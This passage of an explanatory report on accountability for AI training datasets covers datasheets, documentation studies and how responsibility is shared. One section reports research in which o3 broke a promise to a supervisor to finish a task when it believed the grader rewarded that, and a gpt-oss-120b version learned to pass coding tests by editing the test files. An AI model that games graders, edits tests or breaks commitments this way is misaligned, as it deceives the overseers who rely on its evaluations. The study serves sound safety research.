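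*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Compute can be measured, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators rely on companies' own figures for it, while there is no unit for how dangerous a dataset is. The AI Act takes more account of data than the criticism suggests, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the quality or size of its dataset is one of the criteria.

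Gupta and colleagues would rather extend existing rules on personal data, abuse images and classified material to the data given to models. They also propose measuring, for each task, the point at which a model is fluent and further improvement depends on better data rather than greater size. They were still developing that measure when they wrote.

### Who can foresee the use?

Much of the harm comes from what people do with a finished system. British police forces, for example, chose to keep searching with an algorithm they knew was biased. Gupta and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, the risk comes from combining a model with particular data and a particular purpose, and the model alone isn't harmful.

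They also treat whatever a system receives during use as data. Many products now search a collection of documents and feed the results to a language model so it can answer questions about material it wasn't trained on. If a company connects a chatbot to its staff records and the chatbot reveals someone's salary, the people who made its training data did not contribute to the leak. Only testing the finished product while it is connected to those records would reveal the fault.

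Someone who builds a dataset for one purpose can ask whom that purpose affects, but the creator of a general web dataset can't, because the same text may end up in a translation tool, a tutoring program or a surveillance system. That uncertainty is a good defence against complaints about balance, since the right mix of faces or dialects depends on whom the product serves. It is a weak defence for including items that hardly any use requires, such as strangers' bank card details.

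Creators can't escape by declaring a purpose, either, since companies can ignore it, as they did with LAION-5B.

### Data that outsiders cannot read

Anyone with access to a product can test it, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but companies often keep their training data secret. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any popular commercial model was trained on CommonPool.

Companies choose to keep their data secret, however, and a regulator with the power to demand access could end that secrecy. The argument from secrecy therefore applies only to what outsiders can do today, and it does not excuse companies from examining their own data.

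Dataset size is a harder obstacle. Gupta and colleagues agree that people cannot review billions of items one by one, but they insist that this "does not permit the abdication of responsibility". They recommend automatic filters, which they admit are far from perfect. Filters and random samples can both miss a rare fault, and an output test will usually miss it too, unless the tester happens to give a prompt that reveals it.

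### Reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

Models learn some behaviour through reinforcement learning rather than from collected text. Developers give a model tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For coding tasks, the grader often runs the program and checks the results. The model may learn to do the task properly, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because both tendencies produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

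Højmark and colleagues separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They had an AI write thousands of documents, such as style guides and news stories, about an invented world. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders want double ones. Another copy trained on the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. The researchers then had both copies write code and calculated

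gap = R(grader wants the feature, leaders don't) − R(leaders want it, grader doesn't)

where R is the share of programs that have the feature. If the feature appears in 70% of programs when the grader wants it and 20% when the leaders do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. To average over features of differing popularity, the researchers used a version of this measure based on odds.

They did this for three matters of coding style, at four points in a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. They set the grader against OpenAI's leaders, users, and, as a control, an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other parties changed little.

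They then tested a case with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

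The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the model learned to pass them by editing the test files. On one matter of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original.

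The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

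An auditor who read all of o3's pretraining text could not have found this trend, because it grew during later training. Output tests are also limited, because a model that is honest only because it expects the grader to reward honesty will pass them. Training such a model against bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this kind of corrective training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

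### Task designers as dataset creators

There is a good case that the people who write the tasks and the grader are dataset creators. A collection of tasks is a dataset in the ordinary sense, and a grader does the job of a label. The designer writes a rule for judging any answer instead of attaching the right answer to each example.

The rule can measure the wrong thing, as the label in the hospital software did. Redwood's grader rewarded code that passed the tests, but a programmer would want code that works. Redwood was studying cheating, but Højmark and colleagues say cheating is also common in companies' ordinary training on coding tasks. It is reasonable to ask task designers what their grader rewards, how that differs from what they want, and how they tried to cheat the grader before training began.

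The comparison has limits. The model learns from its own attempts, which don't exist until training starts, so nobody can read them beforehand as a curator can read a sample of web pages. A coding exercise also has no data subject whose consent the designer could seek. And a company that keeps its tasks private shapes only its own models, so the argument about roots and leaves is weaker. Its designers can still read a sample of the high-scoring attempts during training and change the grader if it has rewarded cheating.

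## Documenting datasets

An auditor who reads a dataset can see what is in it, but not what its creators removed or why. Dodge and colleagues could work out whose writing C4's word list had removed only because the C4 team had published its recipe, which let outsiders rebuild the dataset without that filter. A written record can also help creators notice choices they didn't realize they had made, and help users find out whether a dataset suits their purpose before they build on it. But a record supplies only the information stage of accountability, so somebody still has to read it and be able to act on it.

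### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating limits and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposes that dataset creators do the same for each dataset. Its 57 questions are grouped into seven sections that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Section | Questions | One of them, shortened | A case where the answer matters |
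|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | Who funded the dataset? | A company that sells to the police partly funded QMUL-SurvFace |
| Composition | 16 | Does the dataset rely on outside resources, and will they stay the same? | A fifth of CommonPool's links had stopped working by 2025 |
| Collection process | 12 | Did the people in the data know about the collection and consent to it? | DukeMTMC's students had only posters to warn them |
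| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 4 | Did the creators also save the raw data? | C4's word list discarded millions of harmless pages |
| Uses | 6 | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | Companies advertised their scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild |
| Distribution | 7 | Have third parties restricted the data? | Books3 contained pirated books under a permissive licence |
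| Maintenance | 8 | How will users learn that a version is obsolete? | Users of MS-Celeb-1M found a dead link |

Creators can skip some questions if their dataset doesn't relate to people. Gebru and colleagues interpret "relate" broadly to include any text that people wrote, so the creators of a web-text dataset have to answer the questions about consent.

Creators should read the questions about composition and collection before they gather any data, and answer those about distribution and maintenance before they release it. If they first see the question about consent a week before a conference deadline, it is too late to ask people, and they can only report that they didn't.

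Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies fill them in. They reworded questions that teams could answer with just yes or no. They moved legal and ethical questions out of a separate section and into the relevant stages of the work, where teams were more likely to answer them. On the advice of lawyers, they replaced questions about compliance with questions about facts. A creator now reports whether people consented, and leaves others to judge whether the collection was lawful.

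Other forms suit particular data or readers. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the speakers and annotators of language datasets. A data statement for the hate-speech datasets that Sap and colleagues studied could have stated whether the annotators knew African American English. The Data Nutrition Project's labels condense the main facts into a short standard format, like the panel on a food packet. Data cards are lighter than datasheets and are meant for the mixed teams that build products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a datasheet should explain technical decisions, such as why the creators estimated missing values instead of deleting those rows. Without that explanation, the next user has to work out the reason from the data.

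### Datasets as infrastructure

Hutchinson and colleagues, who all worked at Google, want records to begin before a dataset exists because they see datasets as infrastructure. Like a computer network, a dataset supports many other things, and people stop noticing it until it fails. Machine learning researchers compare models on a shared benchmark, so they explain the differences between models at length and treat the benchmark as fixed. Because the field undervalues work on datasets, their creators document them poorly, which makes them even easier to take for granted.

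If datasets are infrastructure, then making one is engineering. Engineers build for a purpose, so a dataset should be judged by whether it serves its purpose, and having "real" contents is not enough. Every dataset also simplifies the world and leaves things out. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore recommend treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent", and they borrow the documents that software engineers write at each stage of a project.

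| Document | Questions for its writers | Who writes or contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Do we need data? For whom and for what uses? What properties must it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will we meet the requirements, and what will we give up? | Design owner, domain expert, reviewer |
| Implementation diary | How did we carry out the design, why that way, and what surprised us? | Implementation owner, people who create and label the data |
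| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance plan | How will we find and fix errors and out-of-date data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

Giving each document a separate owner addresses what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. When many people each do part of a job, each can blame the others. If one person has signed the design document, a critic of the design knows whom to ask.

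Requirements and design are easy to confuse. A programmer may first require that a function return a sorted list, and then choose one of several ways to sort it. A dataset team that doesn't set its requirements first tends to adjust them to fit whatever data it already has. Computer logs usually show what happened, so the diary, like the comments in a program, should explain why.

### The five documents for an imagined face dataset

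Suppose a housing association wants tenants to unlock the front door with their faces, and asks a small team to build a dataset for testing the software. Many of the headings in this example come from templates by Hutchinson and colleagues.

**Requirements specification.** The owner records that the software will decide who gets into the building, and that this affects tenants, carers and visitors. Under "non-intended uses" she lists searching for people in crowds. Older tenants tell her they worry about being locked out at night, so she requires pictures taken by day and by night. She also requires 150 people in each of six groups, made up of two ranges of skin tone and three age bands. The number comes from the usual formula for the uncertainty of a measured rate:

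standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the software wrongly rejects 5% of people, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.8 percentage points in a test of 150 people and 6.9 in a test of ten. A team that photographed whoever was at hand might have had only ten older people with darker skin, and could not have told a 5% failure rate from a 15% one. Recording the number of people tested exposes that risk before the software locks anyone out.

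**Design document.** The design owner rejects a scraped face dataset because the people in it never agreed and most of the pictures were taken in good light. The team will instead pay 900 volunteers for two pictures each. The owner enters the association's register of tenants in the template's space for datasets that nobody should combine with this one. Filling in that space reveals that the association could follow named tenants as they come and go, a possible harm that the pictures alone don't reveal.

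**Implementation diary.** On 3 May, the person running the photography writes that the quality-checking software rejected 90 night pictures as too dark, 70 of which show people with darker skin. The team accepted the rejections because it could not replace the lamp until June. C4's word list did similar damage, but anyone who reads this diary can learn what happened and ask why the team didn't wait for the lamp.

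In the testing report, the data scientist checks each requirement. The dataset has only 110 usable night pictures of darker-skinned people over 65, so it fails the requirement for that group. The adversarial tester notices that the file names include flat numbers, which would tell anyone with the dataset where each person lives. The template also requires a list of what the team did not test. The team lists people who wear headscarves, because too few volunteers wore one.

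Under the maintenance plan, the maintainer keeps a list of everyone who receives a copy, deletes a tenant's pictures on request, and tells the recipients to do the same. The association pays for three years of this, and then the team deletes everything. A team that tried to write this plan would find out whether anyone could reach the people who hold old copies. Duke could not reach the people who had copies of DukeMTMC.

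The example makes the method look better than it might in practice, because the imagined team records its own failings. A real team might leave out the entry about the lamp. The testing report would still show that 40 pictures were missing from one group, so a dishonest team would have to falsify two documents written by different people. Hutchinson and colleagues don't test whether these documents reduce harm. They call them necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and ask for studies of what documentation costs and achieves.

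### How complete the records are

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) examined the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. Very few pages had more than half of the information on the paper's checklist, which was based largely on datasheets.

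| Information on the download page | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95% |
| Number of items | 90% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| Who paid for the dataset | 6% |
| Whether people consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it | 0% |

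Dataset creators describe what a user needs to get started but omit most of what a critic would want to know. Some of the missing information may be in research papers, which Rondina and colleagues chose not to examine. They also recorded only whether information was present, not whether it was correct.

Documentation varied greatly by website. All 25 datasets on OpenML and all 25 on the UC Irvine site had a licence, but only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. Every dataset on Kaggle and OpenML had summary statistics, and none on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such gaps to the forms that the sites provide. Adding a consent field to those forms would take little work, but people could fill it in wrongly, as they have with many licence labels on Hugging Face.

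Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, studied all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of March 2023. The site offers a template for describing a dataset, called a dataset card. Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything in it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five main sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, or users may press the creators of popular datasets for better cards, and the figures don't show which.

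Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards by hand and found that only 9% had content in that section.

Dataset creators seem to document more when a publisher expects it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and encourages authors to attach a document such as a datasheet. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the track with papers in journals that publish scientific datasets. Social concerns appeared in 58% of the conference papers and 12% of the journal papers. Limits on how far the data generalise appeared in 65% of the conference papers and 8% of the journal papers. Part of the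 gap may be because machine learning researchers have heard more about these problems than researchers in fields such as geology.

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) drew on library and archive practice, where standards are higher, to write a scoring guide with 19 headings, from the dataset's purpose to its environmental footprint. Each heading has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails, and a standard of excellence. Of the 25 datasets they scored from the NeurIPS track, six had no datasheet or similar document, and the other 19 had documents with gaps. Some creators had altered the standard questions and lost important ones in the process, and others gave answers that were ambiguous or impossible to check.

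Scoring the datasets was also hard. Three raters judged whether one dataset would stay reliable when people reused it, and gave it three different scores: "none", "partial" and "full". Engineers call something reliable if it keeps working, while archivists call a record reliable if it accurately represents the facts it describes. Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last, but the team can't say whether the guide had improved or the raters had learned to agree. The same researchers then scored 60 datasets for *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), and concluded that creators most need to write more about environmental footprint, ethics and data management.

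### Do datasheets change what users do?

Most of this research counts what creators wrote, and far less of it looks at how readers use the documents. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, noted that nobody yet knew whether engineers would use such documents or whether the documents would help. In an experiment published the following year, Boyd gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The eleven who also got a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others.

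That is encouraging, but the group was small and the engineers were not under pressure to ship anything. They could point out a problem without having to act on it, whereas a team in a company might have to find another dataset. No study described here measures how often a datasheet leads a team to change datasets.

### CommonPool's datasheet

CommonPool's creators published a datasheet in which they wrote that, because of the dataset's size and its origin on the internet, "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". Hong and colleagues later confirmed this when they found passports, bank cards and résumés in it.

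The warning was honest, but it prevented very little. Readers could not tell from it even roughly how many passports the pool contained, and they had no way to find them. Everyone who downloaded the pool had to look for what the curators had left in. The people in the pictures had no reason to know the warning existed, though it mattered most to them.

Documentation helped the critics. Because the curators had published the error rates of the face detector they chose, anyone could calculate that it would miss hundreds of millions of faces. The curators could have made this calculation themselves and put the result in the datasheet. But "We estimate that 200 million faces are not blurred" is harder to publish than "highly likely", because readers will ask why the team released the dataset anyway.

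Sometimes dataset creators who consider the questions about use should decide not to release the data. *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a second paper from the interviews with dataset creators, reports that Julien Cornebise worked on a dataset of satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur. His team never released it, because an army or a terrorist group might have used it to find targets. A datasheet warning against military use would not have protected the villagers.

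### Cost and automation

Gebru and colleagues say that filling in a datasheet will always take time. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites recent studies which found that documentation is often inconsistent or incomplete, and that organisations give people little incentive to write it.

Dataset creators can recover some of the time they spend on documentation. Cornebise's team published the code that builds WorldStrat, a satellite dataset, so when they found a mistake they could correct it and run the code again. The creator of a language benchmark told Orr and Crawford that his team had to start over partway through and found it hard to recreate what they had done.

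Software can also do part of the documentation. Croissant is a standard format for describing datasets so that programs can read the descriptions, and large hosting sites generate it automatically. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the 2025 NeurIPS track (85.7%) had a Croissant file that anyone could retrieve. Among the 425 papers whose data had a public address, 423 had the file.

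That is a high rate, but the basic file mostly covers structure, such as file names, fields and licence. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes an extension that adds 20 attributes on responsible use, drawn from datasheets, data cards and similar forms, and presents a system for extracting this information automatically. Such a system can extract only what the creators wrote down. If they never recorded whether people consented, it can only leave the field blank or guess.

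Language models can also write descriptions, but *Less Is More?* (2026) finds that giving a model more information about a dataset can make its description worse. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the questions are meant to make creators think, and creators who accept a fluent answer from a model may not have thought at all. It seems sensible to let software count the items and copy the licence, and to have people write the reasons for decisions about the data.

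### Box-ticking and the penalty for honesty

A datasheet can be complete and still describe a bad dataset. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that even the improved NeurIPS rules mainly require description, and proposes scoring datasets against explicit quality criteria. Bhardwaj's raters disagreed with one another, which suggests that such scores will be rough, at least at first. Numbers are harder to fake than prose, so a reviewer could learn more by asking for measurements, such as how many people are in each group or how many faces the detector missed in a sample.

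Disclosing a dataset's flaws can also hurt a paper's chances of publication. Amir Zamir, who helped create two widely used vision datasets, told Orr and Crawford that papers which admit flaws get rejected more often, because "reviewers would just look at limitations and copy-paste into a review". He still advises creators to state the limitations, even if they do so later. This is one person's impression, but creators do have an incentive to keep quiet about flaws if reviewers can't see them otherwise.

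A conference could weaken that incentive by telling reviewers to penalise undisclosed flaws more heavily than disclosed ones. Reviewers would then have to look for undisclosed flaws, which takes time they may not have. The high rates of disclosure on the NeurIPS track show that many authors admit limitations and still get published, although nobody has counted the papers that admitted limitations and were rejected.

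### Secret and very large datasets

Companies seldom disclose what data they train models on, so outsiders can't read the documentation even if it exists. Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying out datasheets internally. An internal datasheet can still help a colleague choose data or help an internal auditor object to a dataset, but the company decides whether to act on the objection. This is one reason the European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

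A company's worry about competitors also doesn't apply to every question about its dataset. Revealing which websites it scraped might help a rival, but admitting that it never checked the data for passports would embarrass the company without teaching the rival much.

A record of the decisions behind a dataset doesn't grow with the number of items, so very large datasets are easier to document than their creators suggest when they say that nobody can describe billions of items. CommonPool went through about half a dozen processing steps, and a team can explain each in a page whether the pool holds a million pictures or ten billion. When people collect data faster than they describe it, they build up what researchers call "documentation debt", and Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a recommendation that teams set aside time for documentation.

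Describing the contents does get harder, but a random sample can put a numerical limit on what is there, which is far more informative to users than "highly likely". If a team carefully checks n randomly chosen items and finds no passports, it can be about 95% confident that passports make up less than 3/n of the dataset. If it found none in 10,000 pictures from CommonPool, there could still be up to 3.8 million passports in the whole pool. Finding none in 12.8 million, the number that Hong and colleagues searched, would lower the limit to about 3,000, provided the check missed nothing.

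## Dividing responsibility among creators, users and companies

Even a good record of who made each decision about a dataset doesn't settle who should answer for the harm that follows, and the people named in it often think someone else should.

### What creators say

Orr and Crawford interviewed their 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022. They looked for the people behind the most cited datasets of the time, including Common Crawl, C4 and LAION-5B. Most worked at universities or nonprofits. Employees of private companies were generally reluctant to talk, so the interviews contain little about the datasets that big technology companies make for themselves.

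The creators felt constant pressure to make datasets bigger. McAuley, who made a dataset of Amazon reviews, began by asking how large such a collection could be. Nagel of Common Crawl heard complaints that even its archive of the web was "not big enough, or not complete enough". Users of MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, kept asking for more personal details about the people who rated the films.

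Some dataset creators were short of money, time or staff. Gould's team, which filmed people assembling IKEA furniture, wanted a balance of men and women but ended up with too many men because it couldn't afford to throw away footage it already had. Nagel was the only person able to collect and prepare Common Crawl's data for release, so he took on only jobs he could finish quickly. He also preferred improving future crawls to cleaning old ones. But people still use the old crawls, and CommonPool's curators used snapshots going back to 2014.

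To save work, creators relied on other people's judgement. Some used ready-made filters, such as C4's word list. The team behind TweetEval, a benchmark built from existing collections of tweets, didn't check those collections for bias because most had already appeared in published papers. A creator of the language benchmark GLUE regarded heavily cited datasets as vetted by the community. But a citation shows only that someone knew of the dataset, and even a heavily cited dataset may go unchecked if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked it.

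When discussing accountability, many dataset creators pointed to their lawyers. One creator of YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos, described "navigating a narrow path" that left little freedom. But Orr and Crawford found that lawyers rarely examined what was in a dataset, so the creators still largely chose its contents. Some creators also treated what was legal as a guide to what was acceptable. The YFCC100M team felt free to publish pictures whose owners had attached Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Photographers rarely knew that reuse would include machine learning, and the people in the pictures had not chosen any licence.

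Others pointed to users. Nagel said users must decide whether their plans are legal where they live, and that Common Crawl has no practical way to enforce its terms. C4 was made for T5, a language model built by nine people at Google, none of whom was in charge of the data. A few creators accepted some responsibility. The C4 creator admitted building something that felt "kind of bad and wrong". McAuley said the team might never have made the reviews dataset if it had thought harder about consent and privacy.

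### Why data work goes unrewarded

Other creators also lacked time and staff. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as detecting cancer and assessing loans. Twenty-three worked in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviewees said that new models brought citations and jobs, while nobody tracked or rewarded improvements to data. Clients expected "magic" and didn't want to pay for careful data collection. The interviewees had learned on small, clean datasets at university, but 74% had to collect their own data from scratch.

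Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for an early data problem that grows into a larger one, often unnoticed until the system is in use. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. The researchers traced them to four causes.

| Cause | Share of interviewees affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 54.7% | Traffic cameras moved slightly in bad weather, and software that detects violations failed |
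| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model sent wildlife patrols to the wrong places because most poaching attacks were missing from its data |
| Developers and their partners had different incentives | 32.1% | Field staff left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless |
| Organisations documented data poorly | 20.8% | Collaborators changed a data format without understanding it, and a team lost four months of medical robotics data |

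Of the 53 people, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and counted what people reported, so we can't use the figures to estimate how common cascades are in AI as a whole. But they show that experienced people working on health and safety often ran into problems that the researchers thought earlier care could mostly have prevented.

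The people who collected the data had the least incentive to do it carefully. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the data, and eventually stopped trying. Some field workers made up data when the project paid them nothing extra or paid them by the task. Workers who invent data bear some responsibility, but so does whoever designed their pay. One team gave its partners instant feedback on the quality of the data they entered, which made them more careful.

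Employers, funders and conferences set most of these rewards. Hutchinson and colleagues noted in 2021 that papers purely about datasets rarely got into the leading conferences. The NeurIPS datasets track, which opened that year, gives creators more credit for publishing a dataset but does not pay them to maintain it.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for the harm computers do, including the problem of many hands. She and others revisited them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). On the view of blame she used, a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and the action was faulty. Most of the barriers make it hard to establish either cause or fault. Hutchinson and colleagues had already applied three of the barriers to datasets, leaving out liability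 as beyond their scope.

| Barrier | Ordinary software | Datasets, according to Hutchinson and colleagues | Machine learning, according to Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many people write the parts, and no one makes all the decisions | Roles are vague, and data comes from third parties or unknown labelling teams | Developers build on toolkits and pretrained models from other companies |
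| Bugs | Programmers treat errors as inevitable | Datasets contain problems that nobody intended, and nobody wrote down what they did intend | Developers call wrong answers a normal part of statistics |
| Blaming the computer | People treat the machine as the culprit | People blame "the data" | Developers blame chance, or point to an error rate they had announced |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim rights over software and disclaim responsibility for it | Not covered | Companies claim ownership of the data on their servers and refuse audits by citing trade secrets |

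Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, because a bullet causes a death without intending anything. This mistake is easier to make with machine learning because a model's errors can look like nobody's decision. Cooper and colleagues give the example of software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. It will get about 60 of 1,000 scans wrong, and the developers can say that it is working as promised. But people decided that 94% was good enough and chose the data that determined which patients would be affected by the errors. If 30 of the 60 errors are among 100 darker-skinned patients, the error rate for those patients is 30%, compared with 3.3% for the other 900.

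What counts as inevitable also changes. Cooper and colleagues note that a bug that was once excusable can become negligence as tools improve. Since abuse images were found in LAION-5B, a team that scrapes the web without checking for known abuse images can hardly blame bad luck if its dataset contains them. Many researchers traced unequal error rates to unbalanced data and worked on ways to correct them, rather than accepting them as a quirk of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues take this as a sign that people can weaken the barriers to accountability.

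The liability barrier also applies to datasets. CommonPool's licence did not cover the pictures, so the risks of using them passed to everyone who downloaded them. Cooper and colleagues recommend standards and audits for each stage of development. For some harms, they also favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pays for it, even without proof that they did anything wrong.

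### Responsibility lost between modules

Programmers divide large systems into modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This saves a lot of effort, but it encourages people to think of harm as belonging to some other module. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

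One engineer compared his work to making machines that make pipe. If someone bought his equipment and made gun barrels with it, he didn't see how he could stop them. Another, who had assembled a translation demonstration from ready-made parts, thought the client who deployed it had final responsibility. But a technical lead who was closer to the customers, at a company that made virtual reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers so that he didn't have to.

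As software gets closer to a particular use, control over what people do with it increases, as the engineers believed, but control over the data decreases. A hospital can decide not to use a model, but it can't restore the pages that a filter removed or ask the people in a photograph for consent. Creators and deployers therefore control different things, and each can be fully responsible for their own part.

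Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools, and point out that these chains lack modularity and spare parts. A fault in the data passes into every model trained on it, even though engineers may treat the parts of the chain as separate.

Knowledge gets lost between modules too. A student who was building cancer detection software told Widder and Nafus that he didn't know how an X-ray machine worked, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data. A client asked another engineer's team for "object tracking". When she watched the training videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. The software would have reported them for resting. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up, though the client could still ask another company.

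Widder and Nafus suggest that customers should routinely ask their suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether annotators earned a fair wage, as buyers of physical goods often do. They cite researchers who think this is unrealistic for companies that trade in personal data. But it can work when the buyer commissions the data. Sony AI required the companies that collected photographs for its FHIBE dataset to pay a minimum wage, and it rejected thousands of pictures that broke its rules.

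### Four tests of responsibility

People who argue about who should answer for a dataset usually appeal to control, foreseeability, benefit and capacity to act. Someone has control if they could have prevented the harm by deciding differently. A harm is foreseeable if they knew about the risk or should have known. Benefit matters because people who profit from a risk while others bear the harm will take too many risks. Someone has the capacity to act if they can prevent or repair the harm now, whoever caused it. Cooper and colleagues note that in civil law, too, it often matters who could intervene and who benefited.

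The table applies the four tests to typical cases. Its entries are judgements, and particular groups may differ.

| Who | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who release an open dataset | High over the contents, almost none over use | High for common faults, low for particular uses | Reputation, little money | Fair before release, poor afterwards |
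| A company's internal data team | High over the contents, and the company also controls the product | High, because the team can ask what the data is for | Large for the company, a salary for the team | High for the company, lower for its staff |
| A paid annotator | One label at a time, within someone else's categories | Often low, because the client may be unknown | Usually small | Poor, because objecting may cost the job |
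| A firm that sells training data | High over collection and pay, shared with the client over categories | Fairly high, because it knows its customers | Direct profit | High, through contracts and records of buyers |

Suppose the dataset contains passport scans. The volunteers, the company and the selling firm should all have expected them in scraped data, and all could have searched for them. Once the scans are found, the company can delete its copy and the firm can contact every buyer, but the volunteers may not know who has the data. The volunteers' duty is therefore heaviest before release. Lack of money excuses them for missing some passports but not for failing to look, since checking a random sample costs little.

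If a label is bad because an annotator had to choose between two unsuitable categories, the client who wrote the categories is responsible, not the annotator. The manufacturer of the hospital software that used cost in place of illness is clearly responsible, because it chose the label, knew what the score was for, sold the product and could change it. Annotators bear more responsibility if they invent labels, or if they are medical experts hired for their judgement who can see that a category makes no sense.

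Responsibility varies most when the harm comes from how a dataset is used. If volunteers publish an open collection of faces and an army downloads it, the volunteers have no say in that use, though they could have chosen not to publish. A firm that sells the same faces to a surveillance company knows who is buying and can refuse. A company that builds a product on the volunteers' data chose none of the contents, but it benefits from the data and has the capacity to check it, so it has a duty to do so.

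### Uses that nobody could foresee

Creators often object that they cannot predict what people will do with their data. They are partly right, as even *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges. The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild could not have known in 2007 that a pandemic would lead someone to add masks to its pictures.

But Peng and colleagues argue that many changes in how datasets are used are of a predictable kind. Researchers create benchmarks for tasks that computers can't yet do well. If a benchmark succeeds, the technology improves and companies start to sell it, so the benchmark's creators should expect commercial use. Other problems are recognizable from the start. ImageNet's slurs would have offended people in 2009, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they survived for a decade because there was less public concern, critical research was harder to publish and researchers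 expected less of dataset creators.

The remedy for uses that no one could have foreseen is to keep monitoring how a dataset is used after release. Peng and colleagues suggest that creators list the kinds of derivative they allow and require permission for any others. Creators can also make misuse harder, though they can't prevent it. One engineer told Widder and Nafus that his team had removed tools that made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. CommonPool's curators, by contrast, made faces easier to extract by publishing where they appear in the images.

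### Whether accountability punishes openness

Most criticism in this field concerns datasets that anyone can download, because researchers can't examine the others. Creators of open datasets told Orr and Crawford that they wanted to help people who couldn't match the resources of large companies. If publishing brings them years of bad publicity while companies with similar data attract none, other creators may decide not to publish.

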